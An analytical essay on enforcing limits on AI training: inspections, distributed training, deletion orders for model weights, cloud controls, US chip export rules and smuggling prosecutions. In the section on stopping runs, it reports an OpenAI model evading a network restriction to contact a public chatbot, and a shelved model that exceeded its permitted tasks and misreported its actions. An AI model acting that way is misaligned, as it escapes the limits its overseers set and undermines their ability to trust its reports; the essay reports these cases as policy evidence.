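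The equivalent for AI is the time a developer needs to get from idle chips to finished weights. If inspectors visit a data centre once a year on an unpredictable date and always recognise a prohibited run in progress, they catch a five-month run 42% of the time. If they visit every five months, they catch all such runs, on average halfway through. But if the developer uses ten times as many chips and finishes in half a month, visits every five months catch only 10% of runs. A compute regime would have to base the time between visits on the fastest run a site could carry out. The largest data centres would need very frequent visits or continuous monitoring.

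Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can produce uranium for reactors or for bombs, depending on how long and in what configuration they run, just as the same chips can train permitted or prohibited models. But nuclear inspectors can weigh and count the uranium to check whether a state has diverted any. A prohibited training run leaves every chip in place, so a later inspection may find nothing unless the chips or nearby sensors kept a record during the run.

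The amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb changes slowly, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability. Inspections that were frequent enough when a treaty came into force could therefore be too infrequent a few years later. A state that diverts uranium also has to build a weapon, which leaves time to intervene, whereas a developer can copy the weights as soon as training ends.

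Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on these agencies too, at least to find hidden sites.

### Training across many sites

Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many small sites could weaken any detection method that depends on finding large data centres. He recommends four countermeasures and rates each separately against states and against other developers.

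| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

The registry helps because an operation of this kind needs more chips in total than one large data centre would. It also needs more people to install and maintain them, any of whom could report it. Rahman models his proposed whistleblower programme on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, or $100 million to $300 million on a $1 billion fine. When Rahman wrote, the US Senate had passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal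 chip exports, and he suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training. A regulator could encourage timely reports by paying more for those that arrive before training ends.

Under existing proposals, whether an owner must register a cluster depends only on its computing speed. Rahman would add a threshold for memory, where chips hold a model while working on it. Violations would still be possible, but they would be more expensive and complicated, leaving more for the other countermeasures to detect.

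Short-notice inspections have a precedent in arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Rahman considers them particularly useful here because evidence at one site may lead to the rest, and he advises coordinating inspections of all suspected sites. Investigators can also trace payments, since private companies can rarely buy AI hardware on this scale without leaving traces.

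Rahman thinks that no single countermeasure would defeat a determined state, but that the countermeasures together would make such operations detectable again. The risk of discovery also accumulates with every month a run continues, which pushes violators towards shorter runs with less total compute.

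## What can be undone after a model has been trained

If a regulator discovers the firm's training run too late to stop it, the regulator's remaining options depend mostly on where the model's weights are. A common argument for prevention is that training a model can't be undone, which is nearly true if anyone can download the weights. If the only copy is on one company's servers, the company can delete it in minutes, though it may be unable to prove that no other copy exists.

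| Stage | What an authority can still do | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Run in progress | Stop the run and take the partly trained weights | Power and network use at the site, inspection of storage |
| Weights held by one firm | Have the firm delete them, lock them away or limit their use | Sworn statements, access logs, interviews |
| Stolen weights | Seize servers within its reach, have cloud providers refuse to run the model | Can confirm each seizure but not count the copies |
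| Published weights | Have websites remove the file, penalise people who pass it on | Can check websites but not private drives |
| Methods known to staff | Restrict publication and further runs | Can watch for new runs |

### Stopping a run and keeping it stopped

A developer can halt its own run quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a case from 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A regulator would usually need longer, but even OpenAI's reaction time would have been long enough for a thief to copy a large model. In two and three-quarter hours, a connection of one gigabit a second can carry about 1.2 terabytes, and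 a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte.

Switching off the chips also leaves the saved copies of the model intact. Developers save the weights at intervals during training so they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. If the regulator stops the firm in the standing example after three months, the latest saved copy will have had about 60% of its planned training. The firm could finish training that copy in two months with the same number of chips elsewhere, or in six days with ten times as many. It may not have to finish at all, since the partly trained model may be nearly as good. An order to stop therefore has to cover the saved copies, and the regulator has to find out where the firm keeps them.

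### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

More can be done after training if the developer has kept the weights to itself. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. According to Mint, OpenAI faced a trade-off between a model that persists with difficult tasks and one that reliably stays within its authority.

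OpenAI could decide this after training because it still controlled the weights. It would have kept that control even if it had released the model through ChatGPT, since users send text to the company's servers and get text back without receiving the weights. A developer can withdraw a model released this way, but it can't undo what people have already done with it.

Neither Rai nor Mint reports that OpenAI deleted GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that shelves a model without deleting it can still modify it, use it internally or release it later. Meanwhile, someone may steal the model, or it may do harm inside the company. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell a product that misreports its own work, so the case offers little evidence about whether a developer would withhold a model that customers want and only outsiders fear. The firm in the example would give up $500 million by withholding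 its model, so it would probably do so only if ordered to.

Shelving one model did not keep similar abilities off the market for long. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Both reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings and "high" in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters against dangerous requests, but these safeguards work only while OpenAI runs the model, and someone with a copy of the weights could run it without them.

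### Orders to destroy a model

Privacy law provides the closest precedent for forcing a company to give up a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer hand over its profits. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, a political data company, which had to delete any algorithms that came even partly from data it had taken from Facebook users. CyberScoop counted five cases by the time the FTC reached two settlements with Amazon, one over its Ring security cameras.

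*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study of the remedy, finds that other enforcers and litigants have adopted it and that its scope has grown beyond models built on unlawfully collected data. A compute law could use the same remedy, ordering a model destroyed because its training run was unlicensed.

The best-documented case concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition. The order in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy every model it had developed, in whole or in part, with biometric data from the app's users. The company then had to confirm the destruction under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further records within ten days, interview staff who agreed to talk, pose as a customer and use its ordinary powers to compel evidence. The order lasts at least 20 years, and each violation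 can bring civil penalties.

Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed its compliance report in May 2022. The company covered the destruction of the models in one sentence, stating that it had submitted the required written statements on time. The public version of the report describes no technical test. It is available because the FTC agreed to publish the report after a public comment, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. The company attached more than thirty forms in which individuals acknowledge that they received the order. More than thirty people therefore knew what the company had to delete, and any of them could have reported a hidden copy, though the forms don't show that anyone deleted anything.

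Deletion orders are harder to enforce when other companies hold copies. The FTC required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete its face-recognition images and the algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*, Rite Aid also had to identify those third parties.

In another case, the AI company Clarifai received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. It deleted the photos and the models trained on them only after the FTC settled with OkCupid in 2026 (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that Clarifai itself was not accused of wrongdoing). Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, but gave its assurance about the models to the office of a member of Congress (PetaPixel, *AI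 Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos*, 2026). Clarifai was a known company with an incentive to cooperate, and the deletion still came twelve years after it received the photos.

### What a hidden copy would mean

A hidden copy only partly undermines a privacy order, because the company has to sell the model to earn much from it, and a customer, a former employee or an FTC official posing as a buyer may then recognise it. But a hidden copy of a dangerous model can do damage without being sold.

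Suppose the firm in the example has finished its model and the regulator orders it to delete the weights. Nobody can fully verify that every copy is gone. But if there is a 10% chance that a copy survives, and a surviving copy is as dangerous as the original, the order still reduces the expected harm from $1 billion to $100 million. The chance of survival depends on how many people had access. If each person independently had a 1% chance of keeping a copy, the chance that at least one copy survives would be about 10% with ten people and 39% with fifty.

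An inspector can watch a technician destroy a drive but can't confirm that no other copy of the weights exists. Useful evidence has to come from before the deletion order, when logs could record who opened the weights and where they went. The developer can also restrict how fast data leaves the building. A one-terabyte file would take about three months to get out through a connection limited to one megabit a second, while ordinary text answers could still pass. An employee with a portable drive would get around that limit, so the site would need physical searches too. A regulator that wants a later deletion to be credible should therefore make these precautions a condition of the licence. It would have no such records for a firm that trained in secret.

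Everalbum's 90-day deadline may be reasonable for a photo company, but dangerous weights could leak before it passed. The order also let the company keep material that it needed for pending litigation or that another law required it to preserve. An AI regulator might want a similar exception for one sealed copy, which experts could use to test the model or recognise a stolen version, although someone could steal that copy too.

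### Weights and methods that have spread

A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. If it does, the police can seize servers within their jurisdiction and cloud providers can refuse to run the model. The developer can also use its own copy to find software flaws the thief could exploit, and warn the companies that need to fix them. If a foreign state has the weights, seizure is unrealistic, and the state's official assurance that it had deleted them would be worth little without inspections.

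Once a model has been published, recovering every copy is nearly hopeless. Authorities can have the main websites remove the file, which makes it harder for casual users to find. But if 10,000 people have downloaded it, then even if the authorities persuade 99.9% of them to delete it, ten copies remain, and any of the ten holders can publish it again.

Deletion also leaves the staff's knowledge intact. After its deletions, Paravision reported that it was still selling face recognition ranked among the best in the world, trained on public datasets, photographs of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers abroad. The order allowed this because the FTC objected to the use of the app's data, not to face recognition. A regulator who thinks the capability is dangerous would also have to forbid the company from training a replacement. The Rite Aid settlement, which bans the company from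 using face recognition for surveillance for five years, is a rough precedent.

A team that repeats a run still needs chips, so the authority can watch for a second attempt. But if the staff learned to get the same result with half the compute, they could repeat a 10^25 FLOP run with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold. They could also take the method to another employer or country, and an authority could hardly check what they tell their new colleagues.

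### How much a surviving copy is worth

Weights do nothing without hardware, so authorities who have lost control of them can still restrict large-scale use through the supply of chips and cloud services. If a copy needs 32 chips, in line with the estimate by Sastry and colleagues, someone who wanted to run 10,000 copies at once, for example to commit fraud on a huge scale, would need 320,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's upper estimate of the number an owner might hide is 100,000.

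For some harms, such as the design of a pathogen, a single copy of a model may be enough. Thirty-two chips would draw roughly 32 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite search to detect. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, the same work would take about 8 kilowatts in three years. Anyone with the weights can also store them less precisely so that the model fits on fewer chips, with some loss of quality.

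New models are becoming cheaper too. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam test at less than a third of the cost, and that GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5% of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. These gains suggest that the ability an authority tried to contain may soon be available from another model that needs fewer chips, although prices are only a rough guide to hardware needs. The gains don't make an old stolen file any cheaper to run.

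Rapid progress also supports the opposite argument, that old models stop mattering. OpenAI had a newer model on sale within two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and few customers would buy a stolen model that was already outdated. In cybersecurity, defenders with better models may already have fixed the flaws that an older one can find. The argument is weaker in biology, where a pathogen design would remain dangerous until people had a vaccine or treatment.

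If models improve quickly, however, prevention also achieves less. If other developers will lawfully build an equally dangerous model two years from now, stopping the firm's run delays the danger by two years. That delay could be very valuable if governments used it to prepare defences, but the word "irreversible" suggests a permanent difference.

### Option value and losses that money can't replace

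The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in only one direction. Permanence alone is no reason for special care, as the loss of a wisdom tooth shows. Publishing the weights of a weak model is likewise irreversible but harmless. Sunstein identifies two more useful meanings of irreversibility, one from environmental economics and one from environmental ethics.

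The economic meaning is about the value of keeping options open. Sunstein takes it from a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagine officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest. If the officials will know more about the costs and benefits later, it is worth paying something to wait, because they can still log a preserved forest but can't use the new knowledge once the forest is cleared. Fisher's general version requires uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one choice that can't be undone.

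The ethical meaning applies when the thing lost is unlike anything that could replace it. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger, for example, don't think of the loss as a sum of money. Sunstein stresses that this doesn't make such things infinitely valuable, and he doesn't derive any particular level of precaution from it. But it does show a weakness in the running example, which expresses the disaster as $100 billion. If much of that harm consisted of deaths, even a developer rich enough to pay in full could not restore what the victims had lost.

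Sunstein also warns that precautions can themselves cause irreversible harm. Limits on fossil fuels may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which bring other lasting risks. Likewise, if a delayed AI model would have helped develop a medicine, some patients may die during the delay. Option value is therefore a reason to wait only if it exceeds the expected loss from waiting.

In the example, this depends on whether deletion works. If the firm trains and publishes its model, the expected net loss to society is $500 million. Suppose a year of research could reveal, without training the model, whether it is among the 1% of models that would cause the disaster, and that the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. Waiting and training the model only if it is safe would then be worth about $445 million on average (99% of $450 million).

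Alternatively, the firm could train now, keep the weights locked up during testing and delete them if the tests reveal the danger. With perfect tests and perfect deletion, this is worth $495 million, ignoring the cost of training a model that is then deleted. Each percentage point of risk that a copy survives deletion reduces that value by $10 million, so waiting is better once the risk exceeds about 5%. If the tests detect only half of the dangerous models, training now has a small expected net loss even when deletion always works.

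Waiting a year helps only if research can reveal the danger before the model exists, and often that may be impossible. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator in this position. In their two-period economic model, an activity's effects on other people become known only after a private party has undertaken it, when undoing it is costly. They work out when the regulator should commit not to reopen its decision. One possible reason to commit is that a company may not invest if it fears a reversal.

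In the running example, if only training could reveal the danger, the alternative to a locked-up run would be never to train, which has a value of zero. With perfect tests, the locked-up run would then be worth allowing if the chance of a surviving copy was below a threshold of almost 50%, instead of 5%.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the case for later review is stronger when the private party can signal what it knows about the consequences. A developer might do this by accepting conditions that it would refuse if it expected its model to fail, such as letting an outside body hold the weights. The case is weaker when someone can manipulate how hard the activity is to undo. An AI developer could publish the weights before the review, or build the model into so many customers' products that withdrawing it would be very disruptive. A licence could forbid both until the review ends, but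 the regulator would need a way to enforce that condition against a developer that gains from breaking it.

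## Denying chips and cloud services

A developer that can't get enough chips can't train a prohibited model, so there are no weights to delete afterwards. The United States has been tightening its controls on AI chips for China since the early 2020s, and the results are the best available evidence on how well denial works. These controls aim to preserve an American lead and keep chips from China's military, not to stop training runs above a given size. But a government that wanted to stop prohibited runs abroad would rely on the same licences, checks and sellers.

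### From the order to the data centre

Suppose a foreign developer orders 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about as many as the run in the standing example needs. The seller first checks whether the export rules cover the chip, and then whether they require a licence for this country, buyer or use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that since November 2023 the rule has depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so the delivery address alone doesn't determine whether the sale needs a licence.

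If the order needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. If the order needs no licence, the seller still has to make know-your-customer checks, finding out who owns the buyer and whether the order makes sense for that kind of business. It also checks the buyer's name against government lists, such as the Entity List of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. Sellers may also keep their own refusal lists, such as Nvidia's "no sell" list.

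After delivery, officials can make an end-use check, visiting the site to see whether the chips are there and being used as the buyer declared. If the chips are gone, it is too late to stop their removal, but the Bureau and the seller can still refuse further orders. Until the visit, much of the information about the buyer comes from the buyer itself, and the seller has a financial incentive to accept it.

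### What a cloud provider can see and refuse

A cloud provider keeps its chips and can withdraw them while a developer is using them, whereas a chip seller loses control at delivery. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare cloud providers with banks and airlines, which already have to identify their customers and turn some away. They want providers to protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. As an enforcer, a provider could refuse an unlicensed developer, restrict its compute, or shut down a system that breaks the rules.

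A provider's own records can show how much compute a job has used and probably whether it is training or inference. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider can't currently tell what sort of data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without reading the customer's code or data. The provider's records are therefore enough to apply a rule based only on a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold for biological models in the revoked Executive Order 14110 also depended on the training data, so a provider could not have applied it on its own. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will one day let customers prove such details without revealing the data, but they think it needs more research.

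A cap on chip-hours requires the provider to know even less about what its customers are doing. The firm's run uses about 7 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for five months. If the provider cut off every unlicensed customer at 3.5 million chip-hours, the run would stop halfway, whatever the firm claimed to be doing. The same cap would also interrupt a climate model or a popular chatbot. To exempt those customers, the provider would still have to classify their jobs.

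Refusing service works badly when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and OpenAI had a close partnership with Microsoft when Heim and colleagues wrote. Heim and colleagues would extend the provider's duties to a company's internal use. But a company that has decided to train without a licence is unlikely to cut off its own chips, so the regulator would again have to rely on fines and inspections.

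### The licence rules of late 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau had advised that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, since the user receives no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that, as a result, demand for the chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

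The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

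At full speed, 750 H100s would perform just under 10^25 operations in five months, so the limit is close to the size of the run in the example. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, a company that rented chips up to the limit would need about thirteen months to reach 10^25. The rule therefore slows runs of 10^25 FLOP and is a much bigger obstacle to larger ones. Separate sites count together if they operate as a single pool, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

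The rule also requires an exporter to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, Holland & Knight report. A data centre that begins to serve a restricted company on this scale after delivery needs authorisation for the chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving such companies have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

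The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers diversion unusually likely. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they file reports.

| Duty | Who has to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced chips for Chinese and other restricted companies, wherever they operate | Exporters | Law since November 2023 |
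| Licence for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to those companies | Exporters and data centres | Law since 19 November 2026 |
| Licence for the five diversion-risk countries | Exporters | Law since 19 November 2026 |
| Checks on who owns or controls a data centre's customers | Data centres and exporters | Law since 19 November 2026 |
| "No sell" list | Nvidia | Company policy |
| Refusing or capping developers that have no licence to train | Cloud providers | Proposal |

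The last duty can't be law yet, because American law has no licence to train.

The new rule may face a challenge in court. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill that would have given the Bureau explicit power over remote access. The House had passed the bill, but it was not yet law when the firm wrote. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main remote user was a restricted company, and it advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves.

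### Three investigations

The largest smuggling case concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion that an American manufacturer sold to a Southeast Asian company in 2024 and 2025. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg, names the manufacturer as Super Micro and the buyer as OBON, of Bangkok. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that three men conspired to send the servers on to China. According to the indictment, servers worth at least $510 million reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

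The manufacturer audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. Prosecutors allege that the men set out to deceive both. The department didn't explain in its announcement what first drew investigators' attention. Prosecutors brought charges on 19 March 2026, according to *US Charges Supermicro Cofounder, 2 Workers With Sending Nvidia Chips to China* (Fredly, 2026).

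EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports the status of the prosecutions as of 1 December. Willy Sun, a broker, has pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement of 12 November and will be sentenced in September 2027. The allegations against Wally Liaw and Steven Chang remain unproven. Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang, who ran the company's Taiwan office, is still at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

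Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles, stayed free for longer after his alleged shipments. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him. Prosecutors allege that he sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) adds that two Malaysian shipping companies paid his company more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

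The evidence includes bank records, emails and a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence at the time, so the Bureau had no application to review before the servers left. Lui faces three counts, and no court has ruled on them.

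The third investigation has led to no charges. The Commerce Department began looking at Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity. Business Today quotes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments describing what followed. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

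Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion*, summarises a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China. These are different accusations, since renting the chips out from Singapore may have been lawful at the time. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

The "no sell" list may not have ended the deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites another *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave permission. If so, the government allowed sales to a company it was investigating; otherwise, the list failed to stop sales to a listed company's subsidiary.

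The two departments count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The EconoTimes review of five of them mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. One of those who pleaded guilty owned a Houston company, in a case involving at least $160 million of chips (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, December 2025).

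### The time from shipment to arrest

| Case | Alleged shipments | First charges | Shortest gap | Five-month runs that fit in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai buyer | $510 million by mid-May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 months | 2 |
| Greg Lui | 2023 and 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months | 4 |
| Megaspeed | None charged; inquiry open since 2024 | None | At least 23 months since the inquiry opened | 4 |

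The table uses the latest shipment date consistent with each allegation, so for most of the servers the gap between shipment and arrest was longer. For the earliest of Lui's alleged exports, it could be more than three years. Even allowing for the time needed to install the chips, a developer that received them could have finished a prohibited run long before anyone was arrested for supplying them, and an arrest in California does not shut down the servers in China.

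Denial can work faster than prosecution because it needs less proof. Nvidia stopped approving sales to Megaspeed, at least officially, about a year after the inquiry began. Seventeen months later, prosecutors had still not charged anyone. But a seller that acts on suspicion will sometimes refuse an innocent customer, who gets no trial in which to clear its name.

The delay also means the known cases reflect the controls as they were one to three years ago. Smuggling that began after the November 2026 rule might not reach a court before 2028, so it will be some time before prosecutions show whether the new licences have helped.

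### How many chips got through

Engadget, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that American officials think China has obtained at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling. The figure matches the combined capacity of dozens of data centres that operators were building in western China. The estimate is anonymous and neither department has published its own, but it is plausible when compared with the court cases. If the 27 servers in Lui's case had the usual eight chips each, they cost about $35,000 a chip. At that price, 115,000 chips would cost about $4 billion. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025 would account for about 14,500 of those chips, or fewer if they contained newer, more expensive ones.

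About 0.6% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide would be 115,000 chips, but that number may be large compared with lawful supply to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. If so, smuggling was then the main way for new Nvidia AI chips to enter the country.

Neither comparison gives the leak rate, the share of attempts that succeed, because nobody knows how many orders sellers refused or how many buyers gave up. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August over 130 advanced servers and allege that 74 of the servers, or 57%, entered China. But this is a single case that the authorities discovered, so it is weak evidence of the overall leak rate.

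How much smuggling weakens a compute rule depends on the size of the runs the rule forbids. A five-month run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2,000 chips, so the estimated 115,000 smuggled chips could carry out 57 such runs at once. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same period would take 200,000 chips working together, more than the whole estimate. Export controls that let this many chips through can't keep a well-funded Chinese developer from doing a 10^25 FLOP run, but they could make it very hard to assemble enough smuggled chips for a run a hundred times as large.

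Developers that need many chips should also find it harder to get them, provided sellers judge each order separately. If sellers stopped nine out of ten improper orders, a developer that needed ten successful orders of 200 chips each would have to place about a hundred. In practice, a customer that has passed the checks once can order repeatedly. The alleged $510 million of shipments took about three weeks and would have supplied the run in the example seven times over.

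### Nvidia's account and its critics

Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed a problem with the Thai buyer. Housing that many servers would have taken about 100 megawatts of data centre space, which the buyer didn't have, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia answered that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America" and no reason for suspicion, because young companies use servers as collateral to raise money for buildings. Nvidia also says it has followed the rules, and Engadget notes that nobody has accused it of helping smugglers.

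Growing companies sometimes buy equipment before they have room for it, so a lack of space proves nothing by itself. But a seller could ask for a signed lease or power contract before shipping $2.5 billion of hardware, and an honest buyer could usually produce one. Malaysia is moving towards a similar check. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

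In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and he later said that Nvidia had sampled data centres around the world and found none, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In December 2026 he testified to Congress that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them. This claim is narrower than his earlier statements because it would be true even of a company that asked its customers few questions.

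Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after nearly 12 hours of questioning, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Dan Traficonte, who studies technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia could have done everything in its power and still missed diversion by a sophisticated customer.

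The Megaspeed case also raises a question about Jensen Huang's own position, because he had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He resigned on 12 November after reports of this and another affair, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. He denies having given her confidential information. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of security. Her question is fair to ask of both parties, since the government did not at first require a licence for the route through Malaysia and Singapore.

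Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. It has also introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These measures may help, but Nvidia loses revenue whenever they work. The November rule's presumption of knowledge gives the company a reason to accept that loss.

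### Lawful users and licensed exceptions

Denial stops harmless work as well as dangerous work. The November rule is meant to limit this by exempting systems that recommend products or videos, and by not covering small rentals. But a Chinese hospital or university that wants a large amount of compute for research still can't get it unless the data centre obtains a licence. An honest data centre operator in Malaysia now has to wait for a licence, while an American-owned competitor there only has to file reports. Chip designers with headquarters in Israel and some other countries also can't qualify as "authorized" under the rule, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that don't already have approval.

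The government has also granted exceptions for large sales to China itself. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips there if they gave the government 15% of the revenue, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). That December, President Trump said he would let selected customers there buy the H200, the successor to the H100. The same day, the Justice Department revealed the Houston case, which concerned smuggled H100s and H200s.

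The Federal Register (2026), the U.S. government's official journal, published the conditions in January. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. American customers have priority, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. If American customers took 230,000 H200s, the cap would allow China 115,000, the same number that officials think it had obtained through smuggling. China's purchases may be much lower, since the chip makers also need Beijing's permission.

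Whether such licences defeat the purpose of export controls depends on the government's goal. Selling older chips can earn revenue while keeping Chinese developers one generation behind, but it does little to prevent a training run above a fixed threshold, because enough older chips can reach the same total computing power. A few days before Trump's announcement about the H200, six senators introduced a bill that would require officials, for at least 30 months, to reject applications for anything more powerful than the chips already permitted, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

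### Buyers who turn to Chinese chips

Nvidia and AMD argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, and Huang told senators that restrictions on Nvidia would only benefit firms such as Huawei. Korea JoongAng Daily reports some signs of this. Shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, rose 500% on their first day of trading in December 2025, and shares in Cambricon, another chip maker, had risen 144% in a year.

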